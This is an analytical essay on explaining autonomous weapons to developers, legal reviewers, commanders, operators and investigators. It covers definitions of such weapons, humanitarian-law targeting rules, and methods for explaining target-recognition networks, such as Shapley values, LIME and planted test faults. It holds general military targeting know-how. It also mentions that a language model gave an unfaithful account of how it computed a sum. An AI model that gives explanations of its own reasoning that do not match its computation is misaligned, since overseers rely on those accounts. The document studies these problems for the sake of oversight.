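# Explainability of autonomous weapons in their setting of use, and how engineers, lawyers and ethicists can set the limits together

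## Autonomous weapons, the law of targeting, and the people who need to understand the weapon

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Such weapons predate the present wave of artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles closing on a ship, entered service in 1980 and detects, tracks and fires without waiting for an operator. Armed forces have mostly used such weapons against missiles, aircraft and radars, in places with few civilians. Machine learning, in which engineers tune a program on examples instead of writing out its rules, is starting to change that. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of target and more kinds of place. The people who field these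 weapons, release them or judge them afterwards need some account of what the weapon will do and why, and they need a fuller account if it is used in a crowded street than if it is used over empty sea.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most definitions depend on two verbs, "select" and "engage", where engaging a target means using force against it. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only the individual targets or groups that an operator has already selected. A missile that someone fires at a particular ship is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance.

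The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses the same two verbs and also describes what triggers a strike. Under the definition in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon strikes when sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. This definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Many of the governments that have debated autonomous weapons at the UN exclude mines. Sari offers the reason that a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and does not choose between possible targets.

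The newest wording on what counts as an autonomous weapon comes from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts, where states discuss these weapons under a 1980 treaty on conventional arms. The group adopted a report on 4 September 2026, which nearly 130 countries agreed to, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Under the new wording, such a weapon is at least one weapon combined with technological components, all "operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

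There is agreement on the wording but not on what it covers, as Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which meant that a part counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery did not count, since the battery can fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, software elsewhere may classify it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire, so the combination can change from one attack to the next. The group's Chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, and the ordinary meaning of the words supports his view.

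"Capable" broadens the wording further. A surveillance drone that could feed targets to an autonomous weapon, but never has, might count as part of one, and a state might then have to conduct a legal review of the drone. This also matters for explanation, because nobody can explain a weapon without knowing which components it includes.

Sari finds at least five uses of "identifying" in the group's debates. It can mean sensing that something is there, confirming that it is the target someone chose earlier, or matching it to a stored profile, which is now the dominant sense. Delegates have also used it for drawing up the profile beforehand, and for the legal judgement that the thing is a lawful target. A machine can match a profile, but whether a match amounts to a legal judgement is a separate question, and much of the difficulty with these weapons starts with that question.

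The drafts also show how hard it is to say when human preparation means a weapon no longer counts as an autonomous weapon. Under the December 2025 version of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon could still count as one when an operator had set the parameters of its targets. By June 2026 the draft excluded weapons whose users determine "the specific target or group of targets", but a large enough group starts to resemble a category of targets.

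Some writers sort weapons instead by whether a human is "in the loop" (has to act before each strike), "on the loop" (can step in) or "out of the loop". The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) applies these categories to a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector. The supervising commander can switch the gun off, but may do so too late because it reacts much faster than any human. The entry treats the difference between the categories as one of degree. That seems right, and it is a reason to look at who does what in an actual attack.

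### One attack, from target type to strike

The Israeli-made Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its targets are radars. Suppose a commander wants to open a path through enemy air defences.

| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Specialists load a library of known hostile radar signals | People, perhaps long before |
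| Target type and area | The commander chooses "enemy air-defence radars" and sets where the munition may search | Person |
| Activation | The operator launches it | Person |
| Search | The munition flies over the area and listens for radar emissions | Machine |
| Recognition | It compares each emission with the library | Machine |
| Selection | It commits to an emission that matches, and may have to rank several | Machine |
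| Strike | It dives and explodes | Machine |

After launch, the Harpy needs no further human action. In ordinary NATO practice, people would still make two checks before a strike. Staff validate each target, including whether it is lawful, and whoever is about to fire confirms that the object in view is that target. As Sari describes the Harpy, a positive match takes the place of both validation and approval.

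People have still done much of the target selection. They decided that radars were worth attacking, which signals identify a hostile radar, and where the weapon should look. Sari considers it unrealistic for now to expect a deployed weapon to run the whole process, including judging whether intelligence is reliable, because it has too little computing power and too little information about the wider situation. At the other extreme, a missile that homes on one radar chosen in advance selects nothing. The weapons of interest lie between these extremes, where a human chooses the category of target and the machine finds a particular target in that category.

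Because of that division, the people who configure and use such a weapon will not necessarily know what it will hit, or where or when, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. They act on assumptions about future circumstances. If the enemy parks a radar beside a block of flats after launch, the commander's picture of the area is out of date, and the munition is still searching for radar signals.

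### How a trained recogniser turns a picture into a decision

The Harpy's library is a fairly simple profile. A specialist can list the features of a radar signal, such as its frequency and the spacing of its pulses, and check which of them matched the library. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) likewise argues that operators of defensive systems that fire at objects in the sky are more likely to understand what might trigger force when the profile is fixed and simple. The features that identify a tank in a camera image are harder to list, so developers train a model to recognise it.

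A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, one or more for the brightness and colour of each point. The recogniser, usually a neural network, is a very long formula that turns those numbers into a score for each category its developers have defined, such as tank, lorry and bus. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. The network works in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as turning negative totals into zero, and passes the outcome on. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of contrast, and later ones to larger arrangements.

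The weights start out more or less random. Developers run thousands of labelled pictures through the network. After each batch, a training program measures how far the scores were from the labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. If turrets help to distinguish pictures of tanks from other pictures, the weights drift towards values that make the network respond to turrets, even though nobody programmed in the fact that tanks have them.

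Now suppose the finished network, given a new picture, produces raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for bus. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these into shares that add up to one. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

share for tank = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6 / 64.7 ≈ 0.84

The lorry gets 0.11 and the bus 0.04. The decision then depends only on whether the tank's share reaches the threshold set by the developers. If the threshold is 0.8, the vehicle counts as a tank and the weapon may strike; if it is 0.9, the same picture leads to no strike. Dust or a low sun might raise the lorry's raw score from 2 to 3, which would reduce the tank's share to 0.71. Lowering the threshold lets fewer tanks escape but causes more lorries to be mistaken for tanks.

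These shares are not necessarily accurate probabilities. Only testing in similar conditions can show whether 84 out of 100 vehicles given a share of 0.84 for tank are in fact tanks. The shares must also add up to one across the existing categories, so a combine harvester, which has no category, still receives some share for tank, possibly a large one.

The reasons for the score of 0.84 are hard to follow, even for an engineer with access to the model. The engineer can print every multiplication that led to the score, but the printout would run to millions of lines, and none of them would give a reason such as "because it has a turret". Training also favours any feature that separates the pictures, whether or not it is relevant. If most of the tanks in the training set stood on churned mud, the score may depend partly on mud, and the developers could miss this until the weapon was used near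 a muddy farmyard. A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The ICRC considers using a weapon tantamount to "blind firing" where opacity keeps users from understanding, predicting or explaining what the weapon will do.

### The rules an attack has to satisfy

The most important rules here are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its rules on the conduct of attacks also bind states as customary law.

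The first rule is distinction, which requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops, which can be a lawful target but regains its protection when it goes back to purely civilian use. A tank is military by nature, so its status hardly changes between launch and strike, but the status of a bus depends on how people are using it at the time, which its shape does not reveal. People are even harder to classify, because soldiers who surrender or lie wounded are also protected,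 and to a sensor a soldier putting down a rifle may move much like one about to raise it.

In cases of doubt, the Protocol requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian, and that an object normally in civilian use, such as a house or a school, is not serving the enemy. If a camera shows movement in a farmhouse that might be a gun crew or a family, the attacker needs sufficient indications that the farmhouse is a military objective before firing.

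Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a radar van in an empty field may be lawful when destroying the same van beside a full market would not be. A recogniser's score for "radar van" does not account for the van's surroundings, so it cannot show whether an attack would be proportionate.

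The law also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, which means doing whatever is practicable in the circumstances to verify targets and spare civilians. This includes calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a commander could achieve the same result with a munition that an operator can recall, the commander may have to use it instead of one that nobody can stop.

Lawyers disagree about when targets must be verified if a machine finds them. The ICRC holds that humans must make the legal assessments and that, with an autonomous weapon, they can make them only before activation. On this view, users must satisfy themselves in advance about every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period of its use. Sari objects that the duty concerns the particular object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers as a class are military objectives does not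 establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry, so on Sari's view nobody can fully meet the duty at launch. Sari's reading better fits the treaty, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked". But the ICRC's concern remains, because part of the checking then takes place inside the machine. On either reading, someone has to know how the machine matches objects to target types and how that matching goes wrong.

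The last rule applies long before any attack. States that have joined the Protocol must review each new weapon to determine whether international law forbids some or all of its uses. If an army installs new software that changes which vehicles its munition selects, it has to review the munition again.

### Five people and their questions

Boulanin and colleagues summarize the law as requiring that people be able to foresee a weapon's effects, limit them, and trace them back to whoever was responsible. No single person does all of this, and the people who share the work have different questions about the weapon.

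The developer, who builds and trains the recogniser, needs to know what it responds to and in which conditions it fails. Developers have the best access to the model but often know the least about the place where the weapon will be used. A legal reviewer has to assess whether the state could use the weapon lawfully in the circumstances it expects, and depends on the developer's evidence to do so.

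The commander needs to know what the weapon might strike if it is released in a particular place for a particular length of time. General accuracy figures help only to the extent that this place resembles the one where the figures were measured. The operator, who watches the weapon if the design allows it, needs to know whether it is behaving as expected and whether to stop it, sometimes with only seconds to decide. After a strike goes wrong, an investigator needs to know why the weapon treated the object as a target and what each of the others knew when they allowed it to.

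An explanation that satisfies one person who needs to understand the weapon can be useless to another. An operator with four seconds left can't use a diagram of the network's layers, and an investigator can't learn much from a green light labelled "target confirmed".

In a 2021 talk at the University of Pennsylvania, the philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus claimed that robotics engineers, lawyers and ethicists must work together to explain autonomous weapons in the context of their use. The questions are whether she is right, and how these groups could decide together how much uncertainty about a weapon its users may accept.

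## Explanation, predictability, transparency and traceability

People who debate military AI often use one word for several things that a developer, commander or investigator might want from a weapon. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a report on the subject, "transparency" covers explainability, predictability and reliability, among other things. As a result, an army that orders a "transparent" weapon may receive the source code when its commanders wanted to know what the weapon would attack.

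An explanation is an account of why the weapon does or does not treat something as a target, in terms a given person can understand. Predictability is how well a person can foresee what the weapon will do in given conditions, whether or not they know why. A weapon is transparent to the extent that people can inspect its data, design and inner workings. It is traceable if someone can use its records to reconstruct what the weapon and its users did.

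Explanation and predictability depend on the person as well as the weapon. The engineer who trained a recogniser may foresee that it will perform poorly in fog, while a conscript who first saw it last week may not. Writers also use the terms differently. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reserves "explainability" for after-the-fact accounts of what a machine did, and uses "transparency" for displays that show what it is doing now. Under the definitions above, a live display also counts as an explanation, provided the operator understands it.

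### How the four come apart

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that predictability can be enough for responsible use, using missiles that home on radar signals as an example. The crew knows what kind of emissions such a missile will attack, and nobody requires an explanation of its behaviour. One might object that the crew has an explanation anyway, because the rule the missile follows is also the reason it attacks. A sniffer dog is a clearer example of predictability without explanation, since its handler may know very well when it will react to explosives without knowing how it distinguishes them from other substances.

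The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes a narrow sense of predictability, knowing the process by which a weapon works, from a broad sense, knowing the outcome. The Harpy missile is predictable only in the narrow sense, because the person who launches it can't tell which radar it will hit. The ICRC treats reliability separately, as a measure of how often a system fails, so a landmine that goes off every time someone steps on it is perfectly reliable.

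People can also explain a decision they could never have predicted. The ICRC describes research in which small stickers on a stop sign caused the kind of image recognition used in self-driving cars to classify it as a speed limit sign. An engineer could cover the stickers, see the right answer return, and so explain the mistake quite well, though hardly anyone would have foreseen it. But that explanation covers only one image, so the engineer still can't predict how a strip of torn camouflage netting will affect the next one.

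Even complete knowledge of the model would solve only part of this problem. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) imagines a drone that maps a network of tunnels. However dependable the drone is, the people who send it in can't know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers, and that the useful question is what the drone would do in response to each thing it might meet. That is the right question for testers, but a commander also needs to know which of those things the drone is likely to meet.

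A system can be fully transparent and still be impossible to understand. If a state published the complete code, weights and training images of a munition, anyone could inspect its neural network, but the network would be as opaque as before. Hand-written software can have the same problem. Wood points out that a program may contain too many interconnected functions for a person to work through, even if that is possible in principle. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, note that it is unclear how far inspection prevents hidden interactions between the parts of a highly autonomous system, although many people regard code that designers can inspect and alter as a robust safeguard. Open access is still useful because it lets engineers run experiments on the model instead of trying to read it.

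A log raises a different difficulty. Imagine that a munition has struck a farm lorry, and that its memory contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:03:07 | Camera detects object |
| 14:03:08 | Score for tank 0.84, threshold 0.80 |
| 14:03:09 | Weapon commits to target |
| 14:03:15 | Warhead detonates |

If the log also recorded who launched the munition and who set the threshold, an investigator could reconstruct the whole attack. The investigator would know that the weapon followed its settings, but not why a lorry scored 0.84. To find out why, investigators would need to run the model again with changes, which they could do if the log preserved the picture and the exact version of the model.

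### Understanding and prediction in military systems

Holland Michel starts from the premise that military AI should be predictable, meaning that it does what people expect, and understandable, meaning that it does so for intelligible reasons. His study examines both qualities before, during and after a system's use. According to Spazian and colleagues' summary, reviewers need to understand after an attack why the system behaved as it did, and consider whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated the effects. A good explanation of the machine helps with the first task, but the second requires evidence about what people knew and expected beforehand.

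The study's most useful finding is that neither understandability nor predictability is static or universally measurable. Both depend on the operators' capacity to understand the system and on the environment, as well as on the design. A laboratory therefore can't certify a weapon as understandable once and for all, because new operators or a move from desert to suburb could invalidate the certificate even if the software stayed the same.

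This is in tension with one of the study's own recommendations. According to the outline in *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, Holland Michel wants standardized metrics to grade both qualities. The two are compatible only if each grade applies to a specific combination of weapon, users and setting, and lapses when any of them changes. The study also recommends a common vocabulary, attention to civilian work on the same problem, and research into what determines the appropriate level of each quality. Its last recommendation is to assess whether training and testing can give people a robust understanding of AI and prepare them for its unpredictability.

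Some unpredictability will still remain. Presenting a later study, Holland Michel told UNIDIR that the failures of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The study calls them "known unknowns". A commander can know that a weapon will sometimes fail without knowing when or how, and often cannot foresee more than that.

### Explaining a decision and explaining a system

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides for the US military research agency DARPA, lists questions that users might ask an AI system, including "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?" The first question is about a single decision, and an answer might be "This lorry scored high because it stood on churned mud". The second is about the system's general behaviour, and an answer might be "Churned mud raises the score of any vehicle", which a commander planning an attack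 near farms can act on.

Developers can combine explanations of single decisions to describe the system as a whole. For example, they might explain the model's decisions on 500 test pictures and find that the ground mattered more than the vehicle in 300 of them. But this result holds only for places that resemble those in the pictures, so testing on 500 desert scenes would not show what the model does with wet asphalt.

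Some models are simple enough to read. In a fixed profile like the Harpy's, the matching rule is itself the explanation. Explaining an opaque network requires a separate method, applied afterwards, which produces a simplified description of the network that can be wrong.

Readable models have limits as well. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow with six questions and practically impossible with 10,000. If one of the questions is "Does the vehicle have tracks?", a neural network may have to answer it from the camera image, and the tree doesn't show how the network reached its answer. Puscas notes that easily explained models are also far less powerful, though how much less accurate they are is disputed.

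### Experiments on a target recogniser

A simple way to explain a network's decision is to hide part of the picture and see how the score changes. Suppose an engineer has a photograph of a tank in a muddy field. The engineer runs the whole picture through the network, then runs it with a grey patch over the turret, then with only the mud covered, and finally with both covered.

| What the engineer hides | Score for "tank" |
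|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 |
| Turret | 0.88 |
| Surrounding mud | 0.31 |
| Turret and mud | 0.10 |

Hiding the turret lowers the network's score by 0.04, while hiding the mud lowers it by 0.61, so the score depends far more on the mud than on the turret. If the weapon strikes at 0.8 or above, it would attack this tank even with the turret hidden, but might ignore the same tank on a clean road. The network might also classify a lorry in the mud as a tank, but the engineer would have to test a picture of one to be sure.

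Hiding one thing at a time can mislead when two parts do the same job. If either the turret or the gun barrel is enough for a high score, hiding just one of them changes nothing, and both appear irrelevant. A measure from game theory, the Shapley value, deals with this by revealing the parts in every possible order and averaging what each adds when it appears. If v(S) is the score when only the parts in the set S are visible, and there are n parts altogether, the value of part i is

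φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly those parts come before i. With two parts there are two orders, so each counts for half:

turret = ½ (0.92 − 0.88) + ½ (0.31 − 0.10) = 0.125

mud = ½ (0.92 − 0.31) + ½ (0.88 − 0.10) = 0.695

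They add up to 0.82, which is exactly the gap between the full picture and the one with both parts hidden. The mud accounts for about 85% of it.

Real target recognisers do something similar. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), who work at a Chinese military university, examined eight networks that identify military vehicles in radar images. The images came from MSTAR, a widely used 1990s collection with ten classes of target. The researchers divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background, and used Shapley values to measure the contribution of each. The background supplied between 27% and 50% of the measured contribution. The network with the best test accuracy, 98.2%, also relied most on the background, which contributed about half, against 27% for the vehicle itself.

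Differences in the background can explain the high accuracy. All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but the backgrounds varied slightly from one class to another, and features such as the height and wetness of the vegetation change a radar echo. Because the test images came from similar scenes to the training images, a network that had learned to recognise the grass could score as well as one that had learned to recognise the tanks. The first network would presumably do much worse on different ground, but nobody could tell that from its accuracy on this test.

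Developers can work on such a fault once they know about it. When Li and colleagues evened out the differences in relative brightness between vehicle and background, the background's share fell, although the larger networks still used its texture. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment for Clutter Robust SAR Target* (2023) reports a training method that brought the share below 10% in every network it tested. *IRASNet* (2024) describes another network that relied little on the background, across four kinds of background. This is probably the best case for explanation methods in weapons, because they exposed a fault that the usual test had hidden, at a stage when nobody was under fire.

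A heat map extends masking to the whole picture. The engineer slides a small patch across the image and colours each position according to how far the score drops. That can take thousands of runs, so many methods instead calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, which takes about as long as two ordinary runs. A heat map shows where the important pixels are, but not how the network uses them. A bright spot on the turret might be due to its shape, its paint or the shadow under it. Wood retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a heat map of the evidence that a dog in a photograph is a Siberian husky looks remarkably similar to a heat map of the evidence that it is a flute.

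LIME, which Puscas describes as one of the most popular techniques for opaque models, changes many details of one input and records how the output responds. For a picture, the engineer makes hundreds of copies with different patches hidden, collects the scores, and fits a simple sum to them in which each patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Those amounts are the explanation. Fitted to the four scores above, with each counting equally, the sum is

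score ≈ 0.143 + 0.125 (if the turret is visible) + 0.695 (if the mud is visible)

For the full picture, the simple sum gives 0.96, while the network gave 0.92. The error is small because there are only two parts. With fifty patches that affect one another, a simple sum may fit badly, and Puscas notes that LIME is sometimes unreliable.

A counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "on dry grass, this vehicle would have scored 0.35 and the weapon would not have fired". A program searches for the smallest change that takes the score below the firing threshold. The search needs to be limited to realistic changes, because the numerically smallest change is often a faint speckle that no human would notice and that would never occur in a field. Realistic counterfactuals suit investigators, who spend much of an inquiry asking what would have had to be different.

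A different method compares a new picture with stored examples. Just before computing its final scores, the network reduces each picture to a list of numbers, and pictures it treats alike have similar lists. A program can compare the new picture's list with those of the training pictures and display the closest matches. If the lorry's five closest matches are all tanks in mud, an engineer may spot what the pictures share. If a picture has no close matches, it probably shows something new to the network. The viewer still has to guess what makes the pictures similar, and people are quick to see the resemblance they expect.

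### When the explanation is wrong about the model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on, whether or not it sounds sensible. A heat map that highlights the turret will satisfy a tank officer even if the model's score depended on the mud in the image, and in that case the map is worse than none. A false explanation could also have most of the qualities that Puscas says researchers look for in a good one, such as being complete and logical and not overwhelming the reader.

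Masking can itself produce unfaithful explanations. If a large grey patch hides the mud in a field, the score may drop because the picture resembles nothing in the training data, not because the mud is missing. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) argues that Shapley values for radar images often go wrong in this way, and uses a second network to keep the altered images realistic. Li and colleagues, who filled the masked areas with faint random noise, acknowledge that the choice of filling is essential. An earlier study used zeros, which look much like radar shadow.

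The figures of 27% to 50% therefore depend partly on the noise used as filling, and a different filling would have produced different figures. The main finding is more reliable than the exact percentages because other evidence supports it. In earlier experiments, networks given patches of background with no vehicle in them still classified the missing vehicle correctly more often than chance.

Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful in several ways. One is to hide the areas it ranks as most important and check whether the score falls faster than when they hide areas at random. In the invented example, a map that ranked the turret first would fail, because hiding the turret lowers the score by only 0.04. This test also uses masking, so it shares some of masking's weaknesses.

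Another test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned about tanks, so a faithful map should change completely. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some widely used methods still produced nearly the same map. Those methods mostly traced the outlines of objects in the picture, which look convincing whatever the network has learned.

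Engineers can also test an explanation method by planting a fault in the network. They might add a small white square to every training picture of a tank, confirm that the network has come to depend on it, and check whether the explanation method reveals this dependence. For a weapon, though, the most persuasive test is probably to take new pictures of the same tank on mud, grass, tarmac and snow, and check whether the scores change as the explanation implies they should.

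### From the DARPA programme to the present

Much of the early money for this research came from the US military. DARPA planned its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), the programme aimed to help end users understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes three strands of work: more explainable models, interfaces for presenting explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation effective.

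Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggested that testers could use simulations to find out which cues a weapon had picked up and how it had weighed them. A weapon might even engage a target only if its own explanation met certain criteria. Salmanowitz was clear that explanations would not make a weapon any better at telling soldiers from civilians. Having a weapon check its own explanation also works only if the explanation is faithful. If the weapon classifies a lorry as a tank because of mud, but its explanation cites a turret, it passes the check and fires at the lorry.

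The problem remained after the programme ended, and UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still lists the "black box" nature of AI systems among their technological risks. Meanwhile, researchers have made progress in tracing the computation inside a network, whereas masking only compares its inputs with its outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a more readable substitute for a language model and used it to trace individual answers. When the model named Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found an internal step that represented Texas. They replaced that step with the one for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

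This is much stronger evidence than a heat map, because the researchers changed the supposed reason and the answer changed with it. Engineers could in principle test a target recogniser the same way, by finding the internal signal for mud, suppressing it and checking whether the score changes. However, Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

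They also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. But the trace showed that one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. If a weapon produced a fluent explanation for each strike, that explanation could be wrong in the same way, and engineers would have to test it against the computation as they would a heat map.

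## What commanders and operators need to know, and whether explanations help them

Even a correct explanation of a model helps a commander or an operator only if it improves a decision they have to make. Before an attack, the commander decides whether to use the weapon in this place and what limits to set. While the weapon is searching, the operator decides whether to intervene. Afterwards, the commander decides whether to use it again. Commanders may have hours or days to decide and operators only seconds, which strongly affects whether explanations can help.

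### What each decision requires

Suppose a commander is deciding whether to use a loitering munition that finds tanks with a camera and trained image-recognition software. Enemy tanks are using a road through a farming valley with two villages.

To decide whether to use the munition there, the commander has to know what it attacks, what else in the valley it might mistake for a tank, and how the valley differs from the places where the developers tested it. The commander's staff know that the harvest began last week and the road is full of combine harvesters, but they may not know that the recogniser has no category for harvesters. The developers have the test results but don't know about the harvest, so somebody has to put the two facts together before launch.

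The commander can then limit the search area, the length of the search, the hours of the day and the number of strikes. To choose sensible limits, the commander needs to know roughly how the risk grows as they are loosened. If 40 lorries an hour use the road and the recogniser mistakes one lorry in 400 for a tank, a two-hour search will cover 80 lorries and produce 0.2 mistaken matches on average. A 24-hour search would produce 2.4. The error rate can be much higher in some conditions. If the recogniser relies on mud and mistakes one lorry in 20 after rain, two wet hours would produce four mistaken matches. A commander would need to know about the mud, and not just the average error rate, to have a reason to forbid searches after rain.

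The operator needs to see what the munition is about to hit, and to know how long is left, how to stop it, and what it will do if the radio link fails. In the invented log of the strike on a farm lorry, six seconds passed between the munition committing to its target and the explosion. That is perhaps enough time for an operator to look at a picture of the lorry and press a button. Reading why the lorry scored 0.84 would use up that time without helping the operator recognise it as a lorry. Operators can use an understanding of why the munition gives such scores if they have it beforehand, because they will then know when to watch most closely.

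Before using the munition again, the commander needs to know what it hit and whether anything has changed since, such as the software, the season or the enemy's camouflage. Five destroyed tanks look like a good record even if the recogniser was responding to the mud around them. The record may also be wrong. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, warn that measures of accuracy become biased when a military assumes that the people it killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise.

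### Horowitz and Scharre's three conditions

How much of this must people know before they can be said to control the weapon? The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and its meaning is still in dispute. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked at how armed forces already use weapons and arrived at three conditions:

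1. The people who use the weapon make informed, conscious decisions about using it.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. The weapon's design and testing, together with its users' training, give them effective control over it.

They give the example of a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, so a human fires every shot, but this fails the conditions because the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends on sensors and computers for everything, but knows what the missile does and something about the wider situation, and can judge whether the shot is lawful.

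The conditions don't require complete knowledge. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that wants restrictions on these weapons, proposed that a commander should have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that people have attacked places they could not fully observe since at least the catapult, whose stones could not be recalled after launch. Under the conditions, people can also divide the knowledge between them. A pilot may bomb a target that lawyers and staff officers chose, without repeating all their work, as long as each person answers for their own part.

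The comparison with the catapult is weaker than it looks. A stone lands roughly where the crew aimed it, regardless of who is there, but where an autonomous weapon strikes depends on what its sensors find. A user who knows little about the area therefore also knows little about what the weapon will attack. Horowitz and Scharre do see a new risk in these weapons, that a single failure could lead to attacks on many wrong targets, and they propose to address it with testing and training. But the user arguably also needs to know more about the area than a catapult crew did, or needs tighter limits to compensate.

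The condition about lawful action also leaves open how much a commander must know. It requires enough information to act lawfully, but doesn't specify whether, for example, desert test results are enough for a farming valley. The conditions do specify the kind of knowledge required. Users must understand how the weapon behaves in particular environments and where its limits lie. They don't need to know why it behaves that way, so a commander could in principle control an opaque weapon after good testing and training.

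### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood defends a similar conclusion at length, starting from the fact that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Besides radar-homing missiles, these include anti-tank munitions that track heavy vehicles by ground vibration, sound or radar, and ships' guns that assess threats mainly by speed and heading. Users have to know when such a weapon will work and when it won't. Weapons training has always taught this, and users don't have to be engineers to learn it.

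This is true of most autonomous weapons that armed forces have used so far, but a weapon without AI can still surprise its users. In 2003, during the Iraq War, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes this partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crews had good reason to want to know which friendly aircraft the system might mistake for a missile. For that, they needed some account of the cues it used, but not heat maps.

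Wood then argues that most military AI is, for now, simple enough to be self-explanatory, and that opacity is often harmless. Wood's example is the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition in close-range air combat in which AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several respects. These programs are almost certainly opaque, but once jet fighters are in a dogfight, they are unlikely to attack the wrong kind of target.

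That reassurance depends on the setting. An equally opaque program would be dangerous if it chose targets near a civilian air route. The claim that most military AI is simple described the weapons of 2024 and the near future, and it applies to fewer weapons as trained recognisers spread to more kinds of target.

For weapons that really are opaque, Wood argues that explanations are mostly useful to designers and to the people who investigate faults. If nobody supervises a weapon after launch, nobody can read its explanations during the attack. An explanation written in advance would be too long to use if it covered every angle, temperature and kind of light the weapon might encounter, and too selective to trust if it didn't. An operator who supervises the weapon doesn't have time to read a long explanation, and a short one may leave out the factor that matters. Engineers have time to read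 the long explanation and can change the model afterwards.

This argument is persuasive about explaining single decisions in the middle of an attack, but less so about preparation, because a commander doesn't need the whole list of factors. In the invented example of the tank in a muddy field, mud accounted for about 85% of the part of the score that depended on either turret or mud. One sentence about the mud would have been well worth a commander's time. Wood concedes that knowing why a weapon makes its choices might help soldiers learn the "dos and don'ts" faster.

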